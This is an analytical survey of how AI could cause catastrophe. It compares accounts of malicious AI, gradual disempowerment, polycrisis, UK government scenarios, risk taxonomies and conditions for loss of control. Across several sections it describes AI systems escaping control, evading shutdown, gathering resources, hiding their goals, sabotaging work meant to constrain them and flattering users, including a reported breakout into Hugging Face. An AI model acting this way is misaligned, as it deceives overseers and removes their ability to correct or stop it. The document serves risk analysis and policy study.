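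Yampolskiy considered deliberate malice the most important problem in AI safety. People who build an AI to do harm can include every other kind of dangerous feature on purpose, so their system could be at least as bad as anything that arises by mistake. The objection that accidental flaws may never appear in practice doesn't apply to a system designed to be dangerous. He also foresaw AI products to which customers would "just add goals", so a criminal would not have to build one.

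This argument is about how bad the worst case could be and does not show that it is likely. Krueger observed that few people want to kill everyone. Those who do would need enough control over their AI to make it carry out the plan. If alignment is difficult, a malicious builder is likely to end up with a machine that pursues something else. Malice therefore becomes a larger share of the danger as researchers get better at making AI do what its owner wants.

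Yampolskiy proposed making it a crime to create malevolent AI. This would require distinguishing malevolent AI from more effective weapons, which he did not expect to be easy because he believed that armed forces funded much AI research.

Ngo proposes sorting by "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately, rather than by whether the human or the machine has the bad goal. Either the people or the AIs might be in charge, or nobody might know which. Much of the defence is the same in each case. Developers need much the same equipment to monitor users for crimes as to monitor AI for deception. An AI that changes its behaviour when it sees a chance to take over poses a similar technical problem to one in which somebody has planted a hidden trigger. Ngo thinks the size of the coalition matters more than who is in charge. If terrorists are the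 main biological threat, openly available AI looks dangerous, but if states are, it might help the defenders, since those states would have AI anyway.

His approach works well for detecting a plot but less well for deciding how to respond. If a criminal is directing a model whose own goals are sound, the developer can close the account and keep serving everyone else. But if the model itself has the bad goal, every copy may share it, including the copies the developer uses to look for criminals.

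## Catastrophes with no single actor, goal or threshold

Ngo's misaligned coalitions try to seize power, but several writers describe catastrophes that could happen without anyone trying to cause them. In these scenarios, no single AI system is capable enough to be the cause, and no company or state directs events. An analyst who checked capability, institutional setting and objective separately could find nothing alarming.

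Chin rates each kind of catastrophic risk on several dimensions, and rates gradual loss of control "variable" both for how competent the AI is and for what kind of entity causes the harm. This risk is distinctive because many agents contribute to it and no single event defines it.

Two categories in the institutional schemes, Critch and Russell's "diffusion of responsibility" and structural risk, cover harm without a culprit. Neither explains how a series of ordinary harms could grow into a catastrophe, but three more recent accounts try to explain this.

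### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes existential risks by how the catastrophe comes about. A decisive risk is that of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The standard example is a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually.

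She takes the stages of this process from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. The process begins with a local disturbance, such as a bug in an AI model. The disturbance spreads, as when a small trading error sets off automated responses across a market. Disturbances then amplify one another. For example, a government increases AI surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. Society may partly recover between shocks, but it gradually loses its ability to correct itself. Eventually even a modest shock can bring down several systems together.

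Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Unstable markets collapse, and riots break out among people who no longer trust the news or their governments. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

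The illustration fits the definition imperfectly, because a coordinated attack on three continents is not a modest shock. A capability threshold for cyberattack might identify the system used in it, and investigators could look for the attackers. The story makes a good case that erosion could turn a severe attack into an existential catastrophe, but it is much weaker evidence that small disruptions could cause such a catastrophe without a large one.

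Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that none was as interconnected as today's, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows that shocks can spread quickly, but economies recovered. According to research cited by Grey and Segerie, a collapse from which nobody ever rebuilds is possible but extremely unlikely. Kasirzadeh therefore needs to explain why AI would prevent recovery as well as cause the collapse.

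### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their account doesn't require civilisation to collapse. Institutions keep functioning but gradually stop serving people. The AI-run economy is one part of this argument.

The first step in the argument is that institutions serve people today partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and they cannot govern for long if most citizens refuse to cooperate. Cultures need people to create and pass on ideas, and a belief that leaves its followers dead or destitute tends to disappear with them. Laws and elections also protect people, but some of their strength comes from this need for human labour and consent.

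In the second step, AI removes the need for human participation. In the AI-run economy, companies no longer depend on workers, and states no longer depend on workers' taxes. States can also use AI to staff their offices and police forces and to suppress revolts. Politicians may still pass laws, but AI systems advise them on what to pass, draft the text and explain what existing law means. AI systems also produce more and more of what people read and watch. A movement that wanted humans to give up control, or even to die out, would no longer fail for lack of human workers.

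In the third step, changes in one area weaken people's defences in the others. *Position*, a version of the argument for a machine-learning conference, warns that the pressures on each system spread to the rest. Citizens might try to use the state to protect their jobs, for example, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Friendlier laws and attitudes then allow them to replace more workers, which raises their profits again. By the time most people want to reverse the process, they may have too little money or political or cultural influence to do it.

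### Where misalignment comes in

None of these steps requires an AI to disobey anyone. A ministry's AI may speed up decisions by skipping public consultation and still serve the ministry's aims. The AI is aligned with the ministry, but the ministry's interests only partly overlap with those of the people its decisions affect.

Misalignment matters more to the argument that everyone will lose power than to the argument that most people will. If machines do all the work, the income goes to whoever owns them, and the first owners will be human. The post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* finds no convincing reason why these owners, or the leaders of powerful states and AI companies, would also lose control if their AI served them faithfully. Its rough guess is that universal disempowerment with aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe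 from misaligned AI.

The post gives several economic reasons. People who own capital could have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly build more computers. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

Property rights and taxes protect people only while a government enforces them, and a government that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to do so. Someone who lives entirely on investments cannot replace lost savings with wages, as a worker can. People can also keep formal ownership after losing real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although kings long ago lost the power to decide how to spend them. This comparison also partly supports the sceptics, because English kings lost much of their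 power openly, through civil war and revolution.

According to the post, the argument is most distinctive if AI is only moderately misaligned. Such systems wouldn't seize power, but they might flatter their users or neglect their long-term interests, much as in Christiano's easy-measures story. The post suggests that this condition probably wouldn't last, because developers would set millions of fast AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems were aligned enough to make progress, they would produce better-aligned successors. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, and the danger would become an ordinary AI takeover.

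The post also presents the best case for the other side, which its author found more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt and sell it. Customers prefer products that flatter them and play down long-term risks. These customers come to believe that AI deserves a growing share of the world's resources, partly because this belief justifies what they are already doing. People who want truthful AI can still buy it, but they are a shrinking minority. Moderate misalignment could therefore last even after researchers learned how to prevent it, because too few customers wanted the improvement.

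### A catastrophe made of many crises

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (May 2025), the University of Oxford philosopher Adam Bales starts by ruling out the usual causes of an AI catastrophe. He assumes that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, that people will be able to keep up with the pace of change, at least with the help of AI tools, and that nobody will build an AI with an insatiable goal such as making as many paperclips as possible. In his scenario, AI still becomes much more capable and spreads through the economy, armed forces and research. Bales does not defend these assumptions, and they apply only to the start of the scenario.

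His model consists of three claims. The first is that AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and wider access to biological weapons. The second is that these harms will interact and do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. As an invented example, suppose disinformation alone would do 5 units of harm and a cyberattack alone would do 10. If disinformation leads people to ignore emergency instructions, the attack might do 30 units, and the total would rise from 15 to 35. The third claim is that the combined harm will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

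Most of the danger must come from interactions between incidents, because single incidents fall far short of a catastrophe. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Even several hundred attacks of that size would not reach the $100 billion threshold that Saeri and colleagues use.

Bales focuses on harms that make society less able to deal with other harms. Rising inequality can create a group of ambitious people who see no way into the elite and try to overthrow it, with support from people who feel left behind. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 did when it left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people have the most power to act, but they may have less reason than others to do so because they can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what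 is wrong.

From there, Bales sees three possible routes to an existential catastrophe. Dictators, monopolies or a few dominant countries could use AI to gain extreme power and keep it. Competition could lead people to hand most decisions to AI systems that promote narrow interests or crude measures such as GDP. Finally, a deliberate AI takeover would become easier if AI systems already held a great deal of power and society was unable to resist. Bales mentions one explanation for why Spain conquered parts of South America more easily than North America: power in the south was concentrated, so a single strike could capture much of it.

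Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve further study, not that it is inevitable or even more likely than not. He compares this to NASA examining how a mission might fail without having to prove that it will. He deliberately concentrates on cases where the harm outweighs benefits of AI such as better defences against cyberattack. He also sets aside interactions that could reduce the danger, such as a dramatic accident leading to stricter regulation. His paper is therefore useful for working out how a polycrisis might unfold, but it can't show whether the harmful interactions would outweigh the helpful ones.

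### Prevention without a threshold or a culprit

Capability thresholds are a poor safeguard against these catastrophes because developers leave small harms off their lists before anyone considers how those harms might combine. One model might help companies cut staff and another might write slightly more persuasive advertisements, and neither would cross a threshold. Lowering the thresholds would hardly help, since nearly every useful model would then cross one.

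Grey and Segerie observe that responsibility for systemic risks is spread across so many people and systems that traditional accountability is inadequate. A court that can punish a company for releasing a dangerous product would struggle to hold one responsible for slightly reducing humanity's influence.

Supporters of the three accounts therefore want to monitor and strengthen society as well as test models, but they would look for different things depending on the account.

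| Account | What goes wrong | Is a final shock necessary? | What to watch or protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | Society becomes too fragile to recover | Yes | Disruptions that build up across sectors |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions no longer need people | No | How much influence people still have |
| Bales | Harms weaken society's ability to respond | No | The spread of power, and people's ability to reason and cooperate |

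Kasirzadeh proposes a network of sector-specific oversight bodies that share data about emerging patterns. Financial regulators already do something similar when they look for risks to the whole financial system. For decisive risks, she wants centralised international control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and she thinks governments can combine the two approaches. The first of Bales's tentative suggestions is to limit the concentration of power, because it is central to the routes to catastrophe he describes.

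A regulator that looked only for instability could miss gradual disempowerment, because an economy can run smoothly while it excludes people. Chin's entry for gradual loss of control does not distinguish between the two. It defines the risk by a critical event that triggers catastrophe, but its main example, an AI-run economy, could be catastrophic without one.

Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions, arguing that the complexity is realistic and that studying it would help people find early warning signs. That is a good reason to do the research, but it does not yet give governments anything to measure. Her proposal still relies on critical thresholds, though for whole societies instead of single models, and she leaves setting those thresholds to future work.

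### Whether people would notice and respond

A slow catastrophe should give people time to react. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that it makes sense to postpone much of the work on it, because people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have more powerful AI to help. On this view, takeovers and coups are more urgent, since it may be too late to respond by the time the danger is obvious. *Position* replies that noticing the problem may not be enough, because anyone who resists the pressure to replace people eventually loses out to those who don't.

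In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both concentrate on feedback that makes matters worse and neglect feedback that would slow the process. He expects resistance, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

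Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a reaction to the expectation of transformative AI that is strong enough to redirect AI development, possibly before the technology arrives. He also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world, since the European Union's worker protections might soften the shock and China's Communist Party could restrict how companies use AI.

This is a strong objection to a smooth decline, but a weaker one to the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If AI removes that need, people will have the most power to resist while their labour still matters. That may be before the harm is obvious, which is a reason not to postpone the work.

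Aligned AI might help people respond in time. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* points out that the leaders of the main AI powers and companies number only in the dozens. Truthful AI advisers could warn these leaders that they were about to lose control, and the leaders could punish anyone who broke an agreement because they would deal with one another repeatedly. A commenter on the post goes further and argues that corrigible AI, which helps people correct it, would solve exactly this problem.

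Truthful advice from AI would remove ignorance as a cause of disempowerment but would leave conflicts of interest in place. An AI that faithfully serves a government may refuse to help citizens who want to change how that government works. Leaders may also ignore good advice, or agree that they should cooperate but fail to agree on how to divide the benefits. Some might knowingly let AI take over in a century in exchange for wealth and power until then.

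Other critics question whether disempowerment would be bad at all. In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett suggested that a peaceful, gradual loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He observed that the aristocracy lost influence during the industrial revolution and that people generally don't regret it. The sceptical post likewise argues that refusing to hand decisions to wiser, aligned AI could be a grave mistake. But the aristocracy lost power in a society that still needed human beings, so its example is little help in predicting how people would fare in a society that didn't need them.

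### A route or a separate kind of catastrophe

The sceptical post treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at misalignment and power concentration rather than as an important risk of its own. Bales's model gives this view some support, because one of his three routes ends in a dictatorship or similar concentration of power and another ends in an AI takeover, and other taxonomies include both outcomes. Grey and Segerie divide systemic risks into "decisive" and "accumulative" ones, and they list power concentration and mass unemployment as accumulative.

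Kasirzadeh can accept most of this, since she defined the two types by their causes rather than their outcomes. A separate route still matters if it requires separate safeguards. Laws against coups, for example, would do nothing about an elite that gained control simply because markets no longer needed anyone else. The post's author agrees that this would be a new mechanism, because nobody in it has to seek power illegitimately. An analyst adding up the probabilities of different outcomes should avoid counting such a case as both gradual disempowerment and power concentration, but a government choosing safeguards should still plan for it separately.

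## Schemes that combine several axes

Some analysts score each scenario on several axes because any one axis leaves something out. Capability tests would not reveal an arms race, Critch and Russell's decision tree has no branch for an AI with aims of its own, and knowing a system's goal does not show who could have stopped its release.

Combining several axes avoids the problem with OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, where each label pointed to only one of the missing safeguards. It also lets analysts hold one property fixed, change another and ask whether the danger changes. A full list of combinations may include some that nobody has written a story about.

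The drawback is that the list soon becomes too long to study, so somebody has to choose.

### How the British government chose five futures

The Government Office for Science built its first scenarios for AI in 2030 by combining input from more than 70 experts in workshops with general morphological analysis, a method for working out which values of several variables could plausibly occur together. It started in 2023 with five "critical uncertainties", factors that are very important and hard to predict: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. It defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations.

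The office then tested each outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. That left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), which applies the same method to the future of Earth's technology, uses this kind of test. It scores each pair of values from 0 for no consistency to 3 for high consistency, and keeps only the pairs that score 2 or 3. Rejecting one pair removes a quarter of a set of 32 combinations, because any two outcomes from different axes occur together in eight of them.

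The June 2026 edition has six axes because the office separated job losses from adoption, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with its effect on employment. Each scenario gets a score from 1 to 5 on every axis, where 1 and 5 are the extreme outcomes. "Distribution" covers how many companies and countries develop leading AI and how easily people can access it. "Security" covers how well AI stays under control and how far malicious people can exploit it.

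| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what the office considers plausible by 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially more capable than the AI of June 2026. The office assumes no intervention by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see what it would change.

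Four of the five scenarios are revisions of earlier ones. The office added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. That is a good reason to include it, but not evidence that it is likely, and the office gives no probabilities. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) criticizes scenario analysis in general for offering no guidance on how to choose and combine the driving forces, which makes the result depend largely on the participants' expertise. A different group of experts might have voted for different scenarios.

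### Equal capability, unequal danger

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both have a capability score of 1. In both, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity, but it struggles with open-ended tasks and sometimes needs people to step in.

In Slow Burn, organisations give AI little autonomy. Agents occasionally delete emails or documents unexpectedly, and malicious people hijack some agents. But defenders generally keep pace with attackers, and the scenario scores 4 for security.

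Open Frontier scores only 2. Openly available models have nearly caught up with the best closed ones, and users can easily remove their safeguards. States and criminals launch frequent cyberattacks, using AI that can automate campaigns lasting weeks. Operators sometimes lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages.

If the office is right that both futures are plausible, a government that monitored only capability would prepare for both in the same way and could be badly unprepared for the second. It would also need to monitor who has access to AI and how much freedom organisations give it.

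But the office assumed this difference in danger when it built the scenarios. Its staff chose the scores and wrote stories to match. For example, the 2023 version of Open Frontier, "AI Wild West", had a capability score of 3. The office lowered it to 1 so that the scenario would represent a slowdown in AI progress, but kept the serious disruption. The scores are also rough, since an annex gives Slow Burn a distribution score of 2 instead of 3.

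Even under the office's assumptions, the comparison cannot show that wide distribution causes the weaker security, because capability is the only one of the six scores that is the same in both scenarios. Open Frontier also has more adoption and less international cooperation, either of which could add to the danger.

The Hugging Face breach is some outside evidence that AI can escape control well before it reaches the top of the capability scale. It doesn't bear on open distribution, because the model was unreleased and belonged to a single company.

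### Chin's seven dimensions

The British scenarios leave readers to work out their own policies. Chin instead attaches preventive measures directly to the scores, using seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What it records | Measures for each value |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether someone means to cause the harm | Intentional: customer checks, action against malicious users, stronger security, safety cases, controls on technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Unintentional: accountability and analysis of past failures |
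| Competency | Whether AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Competent: capability tests. Incompetent: more trustworthy AI |
| Entity | Whether the risk comes from humans, AI or both | Humans: capability tests. AI: systems that do not act as agents, better visibility of agents, rules for agents. Both: frameworks for working together |
| Polarity | Whether one agent or several cause the harm | Single agent: none of its own. Multi-agent: maps of how agents interact, infrastructure for agents, threat models for groups of agents |
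| Linearity | Whether causes form a simple chain or involve feedback and cascades | Linear: traditional risk management. Non-linear: analysis of whole systems, policies aimed at structures and dependencies |
| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others | Internalised: none of its own. Externalised: impact assessments, systems thinking, better-designed incentives |
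| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier one | First-order: none of its own. Second-order: evaluation of AI in real-world use |

For "single agent", "internalised" and "first-order", Chin only refers readers to the other measures. These values help describe a risk but do not yet help to prevent it.

Chin scores chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear, internalised and first-order. Three of these seven scores, which the most familiar catastrophes share, come with no advice, and two others, "competent" and "human", both lead to capability tests. The scheme is more useful for gradual loss of control, which Chin scores as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear. For those scores, the advice is to study how multiple systems affect one another rather than to check customers.

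Some scores are also hard to accept. Chin scores the harm from biological weapons as internalised, defined as falling mostly on people directly involved in the activity, but most victims would have had nothing to do with making the weapon. Scoring these weapons as externalised would have added impact assessments and better incentives to the scheme's recommendations. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

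A larger problem is that different catastrophes can have identical scores. Chin points out that AI surveillance, which could help authoritarian regimes, has similar dimensions to an attack with biological weapons but follows a very different path. Customer checks might stop a terrorist, but not a government that uses its own system to watch its citizens. A cyberattack that an AI carries out by itself can also have the same seven scores as a deliberate AI takeover.

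Chin proposes using the dimensions to develop broad measures, and tracing each risk's path from hazard to consequence to develop specific ones. This is sensible, but it means that even seven dimensions cannot replace an account of how a catastrophe would happen.

### Entity, intent and timing

*The AI risk repository*, whose authors include researchers at MIT, uses a simpler scheme to classify the causes of its 1,725 risks. It records whether a human or an AI causes each risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each of the three axes also has an "other" value for risks that are mixed or unclear, so there are 27 combinations.

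A harm is "intentional" if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The category can therefore include a side effect that a company foresaw but did not want, which a regulator might prefer to treat separately from a deliberate attack.

The researchers had enough information to classify 1,480 of the risks. They attributed 42% to AI and 38% to humans, and intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. They placed 62% of the risks after deployment and only 13% before it. They warn that too much attention to deployed systems may hide dangers that arise during development. The Hugging Face breach supports this warning, because the model was still in testing.

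These percentages show how often earlier frameworks listed each kind of risk. They do not measure likelihood or severity, which the repository does not record. The researchers have also not formally tested whether independent users would classify new risks the same way.

The three categories cannot distinguish a terrorist attack from a coup if both involve people deliberately misusing a finished model. The repository distinguishes them with a second taxonomy of 24 types of hazard and harm, which lists weapons and the concentration of power separately. Adding one axis that separates such cases can therefore be more useful than adding several that classify them the same way.

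### The three conditions for loss of control

Some schemes use axes to describe a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, instead lists three conditions that must all be present for AI systems to escape human control:

- **Capability:** the system can undermine human control, for example by deceiving its overseers, carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to stop it.
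- **Propensity:** it tends to use those abilities in harmful ways, because it is misaligned or because somebody designed or told it to.
- **Opportunity:** people deploy it where it has, or can gain, the access it needs.

Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, which resources the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. An AI with access to cloud computing might be able to create new computing resources or copy its weights to another machine, while a customer service chatbot without that access could not.

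If all three conditions are necessary, removing any one prevents the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that developers build a sufficiently capable system, a 20% chance that such a system would tend to use its abilities against human control, and a 50% chance that people would then give it the opportunity. The chance of losing control is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%, and halving any of the three figures halves it. The figures can be multiplied this way even if the conditions influence one another, as long as each figure takes the earlier conditions into account.

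Defenders can therefore work on whichever condition is easiest to change. Companies are reluctant to limit capability because customers want capable AI, and propensity is hard to measure in a system that may recognise tests. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports no consensus on which capabilities and propensities an AI would need to cause a loss of control, or at what level they become dangerous, and proposes acting on the deployment context, including by keeping AI out of some high-stakes uses. A power company could keep AI out of such uses before researchers agree on which capabilities and propensities are dangerous.

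The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* named only two requirements, the capabilities and their use. The 2026 edition adds the deployment environment, which makes it clearer what the organisations that use AI can contribute.

Opportunity is hard to remove completely. A capable system may persuade someone to give it access, or break out and take it, as OpenAI's model did when it got into Hugging Face. Limits on access also cost money and make AI less useful, so competition encourages companies to relax them. The three conditions apply only to cases in which AI systems actively undermine control, so they do not cover gradual disempowerment.

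### Separating endpoints from pathways

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates how a catastrophe begins from how it ends. It considers three endpoints: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and the permanent loss of people's influence over the future. It examines four pathways: AI that pursues unintended goals on its own, harmful human use, failures within organisations, and competition that pushes developers to deploy unsafe systems.

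The same pathway, such as misuse, could lead to extinction or to a disaster from which people recover. Evidence that AI could cut off electricity across a continent is not evidence that it could kill everyone, because some people would probably survive and rebuild. Anyone who predicts extinction also has to explain why nobody would survive.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the chance of an existential outcome as the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it leads to a permanent endpoint, plus the chance of reaching such an endpoint without a catastrophe of that kind. They give no estimates, but as an illustration, if the first two figures were 10% and 20%, their product would be 2%. Adding a 1% chance that people gradually and permanently lose their influence would bring the total to 3%. Leaving out the final term would mean assuming that gradual disempowerment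 is impossible.

They also list the factors that matter on each pathway. Capability, access to the outside world and weak safeguards appear in all four lists. Autonomy, persistence and strategic skill appear only in the list for AI acting on its own, because a person who misuses AI can supply the plan and carry it out. This suggests better safeguards and tighter limits on access would help against more kinds of catastrophe than limits on autonomy, though Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a factor missing from a list may still matter.

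Their analysis also shows when the argument about necessary conditions fails. Multiplying factors implies that the danger disappears when any one of them is zero, and they insist that analysts justify this for each pathway. For example, an AI with no direct access to tools can still cause harm if people act on its advice, so cutting off its internet connection would not eliminate the danger. Even when a condition is necessary for one pathway, removing it may not block the others.

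### Four scenarios on three axes

The table below classifies four scenarios by capability, institution and objective. In the misuse attack, a small group uses a general-purpose model to help make a biological weapon. In the coup, the head of an AI company or a government uses obedient AI to seize control of a state. Production Web is Critch's story of automated companies that maximise output until they use up what people need to live. In the covert takeover, an AI hides its goals while people give it control of critical systems. Each cell gives the scenario's position on one axis and the measure that position suggests.

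| Scenario | Capability | Institution | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse attack | Expert skill in one dangerous field. Test for it before release | A small group using a company's model. Check customers and guard against theft | The users want to cause harm and the AI helps. Train it to refuse and monitor requests |
| Coup | Able to replace the officials, police and soldiers whose cooperation a plotter needs. Limit its use in these roles | Leaders who control the usual safeguards. Divide authority and give outsiders oversight | The leader wants power and the AI obeys. Train it to refuse unlawful orders and look for hidden loyalties |
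| Production Web | Able to run whole companies, though no single system need stand out. Track how much of the economy runs without people | Many competing companies with nobody responsible for the result. Agree shared rules and enforce them | Each system maximises output. Train systems on goals that include human welfare |
| Covert takeover | Broad skill, including deception. Test for deception and limit access | A developer or state that hands over control during a race. Slow the race and require outside approval | The AI has learned a goal nobody intended. Improve alignment and inspect the system's internal workings |

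The misuse attack and the coup have similar objectives, since in each case people want to do harm and the AI helps them. They differ in the institution column, so they need different safeguards. Customer checks can stop a terrorist if the company applies them honestly, but not a plotter who runs the company. Preventing a coup therefore requires safeguards that the leader cannot switch off.

The coup and the covert takeover might look much the same to outsiders. Chin uses a human coup as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. Chile's military overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973, six months after his coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44%. He could do little to stop the armed forces from turning against him, and the dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years. An AI takeover could be as sudden and as hard to reverse.

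The two differ in the objective column. An AI that reliably obeys its operators would not launch a takeover of its own, but it would be an ideal tool for a coup. This is an example of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's warning about alignment and misuse.

The Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario shows why inspection and limits on access matter in the covert case. The leading AI system in the scenario sabotages work that might limit its freedom, but its failures look like isolated incidents and the repairs seem to work. Behavioural tests might not expose such a system. People put it in charge of critical systems because they were afraid of losing an arms race, and it could do much less damage without that access.

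Production Web is the hardest of the four to prevent by removing one condition. In the other three, stopping the group, the leader or the AI would prevent the catastrophe. In Production Web, competitors could take over the business of any company that withdrew, so a condition necessary for the catastrophe may be one that nobody can remove alone.

### Correlated axes and empty cells

A combined scheme is easiest to use if each axis can change without affecting the others. The Government Office for Science's glossary recommends independent axes, but an annex to its scenarios describes many connections between the axes used there. More capable AI probably means less security, less international cooperation and development by fewer companies. More secure AI encourages adoption, and also job losses, because it needs less human supervision. Some connections can work in either direction. For instance,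 poor security might prompt countries to cooperate or result from their failure to do so.

Six connected scores contain less information than six independent ones. Because they are connected, a policy aimed at one axis can also change another. For example, a government that promoted open models to reduce concentration would also make misuse harder to monitor.

A single axis can also combine things that should be separate. The office's security score covers both whether AI obeys its operators and whether malicious people can exploit it. In a coup with obedient AI, the first part would be high and the second low, and an average would hide both facts.

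Some combinations are missing from a set of scenarios because they are impossible, and others because nobody thought of them or chose to include them. A gap doesn't show which reason applies, so gaps like those in Turchin and Denkenberger's grid and among the threat models DeepMind reviewed are worth investigating.

The British scenarios also include no future in which extremely capable AI remains under control. Only Take-Off has a capability score of 5, and its security score is 1. Its 2023 predecessor, "AI on a Knife Edge", had a safety score of 4, which the office lowered when it merged that scenario with another about unpredictable AI. The new version describes misalignment more clearly, but officials can no longer use the set to test policies for a world in which the most powerful AI does exactly what a few people tell it to do.

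Selecting scenarios can create further gaps. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set, it assumed high capability and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That was reasonable, since the department was mainly interested in how the health system would use advanced AI. But the selection also removed Open Frontier, the only scenario in which leading AI is widely distributed. This left no distribution score above 3, although the department had not set out to exclude higher scores.

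No set of scenarios can cover every combination of scores, because six axes with five scores each have 15,625 combinations, far too many to turn into stories. Checking pairs of scores for consistency is more manageable, since there are 15 pairs of axes and 25 pairs of scores for each, or 375 in all. Rejecting one pair removes 625 combinations, even if the rejection is a mistake, and a pair that seems inconsistent may become plausible when a third condition changes. Chin's dimensions allow 192 combinations, and the six risks in the paper cover at most 40 of them, even if "variable" counts as every possible value.

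Another solution is to use fewer axes for each kind of catastrophe. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) has six two-ended axes but applies only three to each scenario class, which reduces the combinations per class from 64 to eight. This makes the choice of axes important. For preventing a coup, for example, it is more useful to know whether the plotter has legitimate authority over the AI than whether the harm is first-order, because the plotter's authority determines who else needs the power to say no.

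## Whether concentrating control over AI prevents catastrophe

Rules about who must approve a dangerous step are easier to enforce when three organisations control advanced AI than when three thousand do. It is also easier to keep a few developers from racing, and criminals have fewer places to steal a dangerous model from. But the leaders of a concentrated project have a better chance of seizing power, and if its one system fails, the failure can affect everyone. When control is spread widely, a single leader or faulty system cannot easily dominate, but more developers cut corners to keep up and more people can misuse AI, as in the British government's Open Frontier scenario. Critch and Russell's two kinds of weaponisation, by criminals and by states, therefore call for opposite policies, since concentrating control keeps AI away from criminals but leaves it with states and large companies.

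### One superintelligence or many

In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper for the Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with many superintelligences than with one. They suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If a single superintelligence defeats all the others, humanity has roughly a 10% chance of being safe. If a large population survives, about 10% of its members will be aligned and can advocate for people. Humans might also gain influence by joining a coalition of AIs, much as small states do in international politics.

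The argument uses the law of large numbers to go from a 10% chance that each AI is aligned to about 10% of AIs being aligned. This works only if the AIs' chances are largely independent. If every developer uses the same training method, and that method has a 10% chance of working, then either all the AIs are aligned or none are, so having a thousand of them is no safer than having one. The table gives the chances for ten AIs and adds a case in which alignment usually succeeds.

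| Chance that each AI is aligned | Outcome | One AI, or ten that succeed or fail together | Ten AIs with independent chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | At least one is aligned | 10% | 65% |
| 10% | All are aligned | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 90% | At least one is aligned | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | All are aligned | 90% | 35% |

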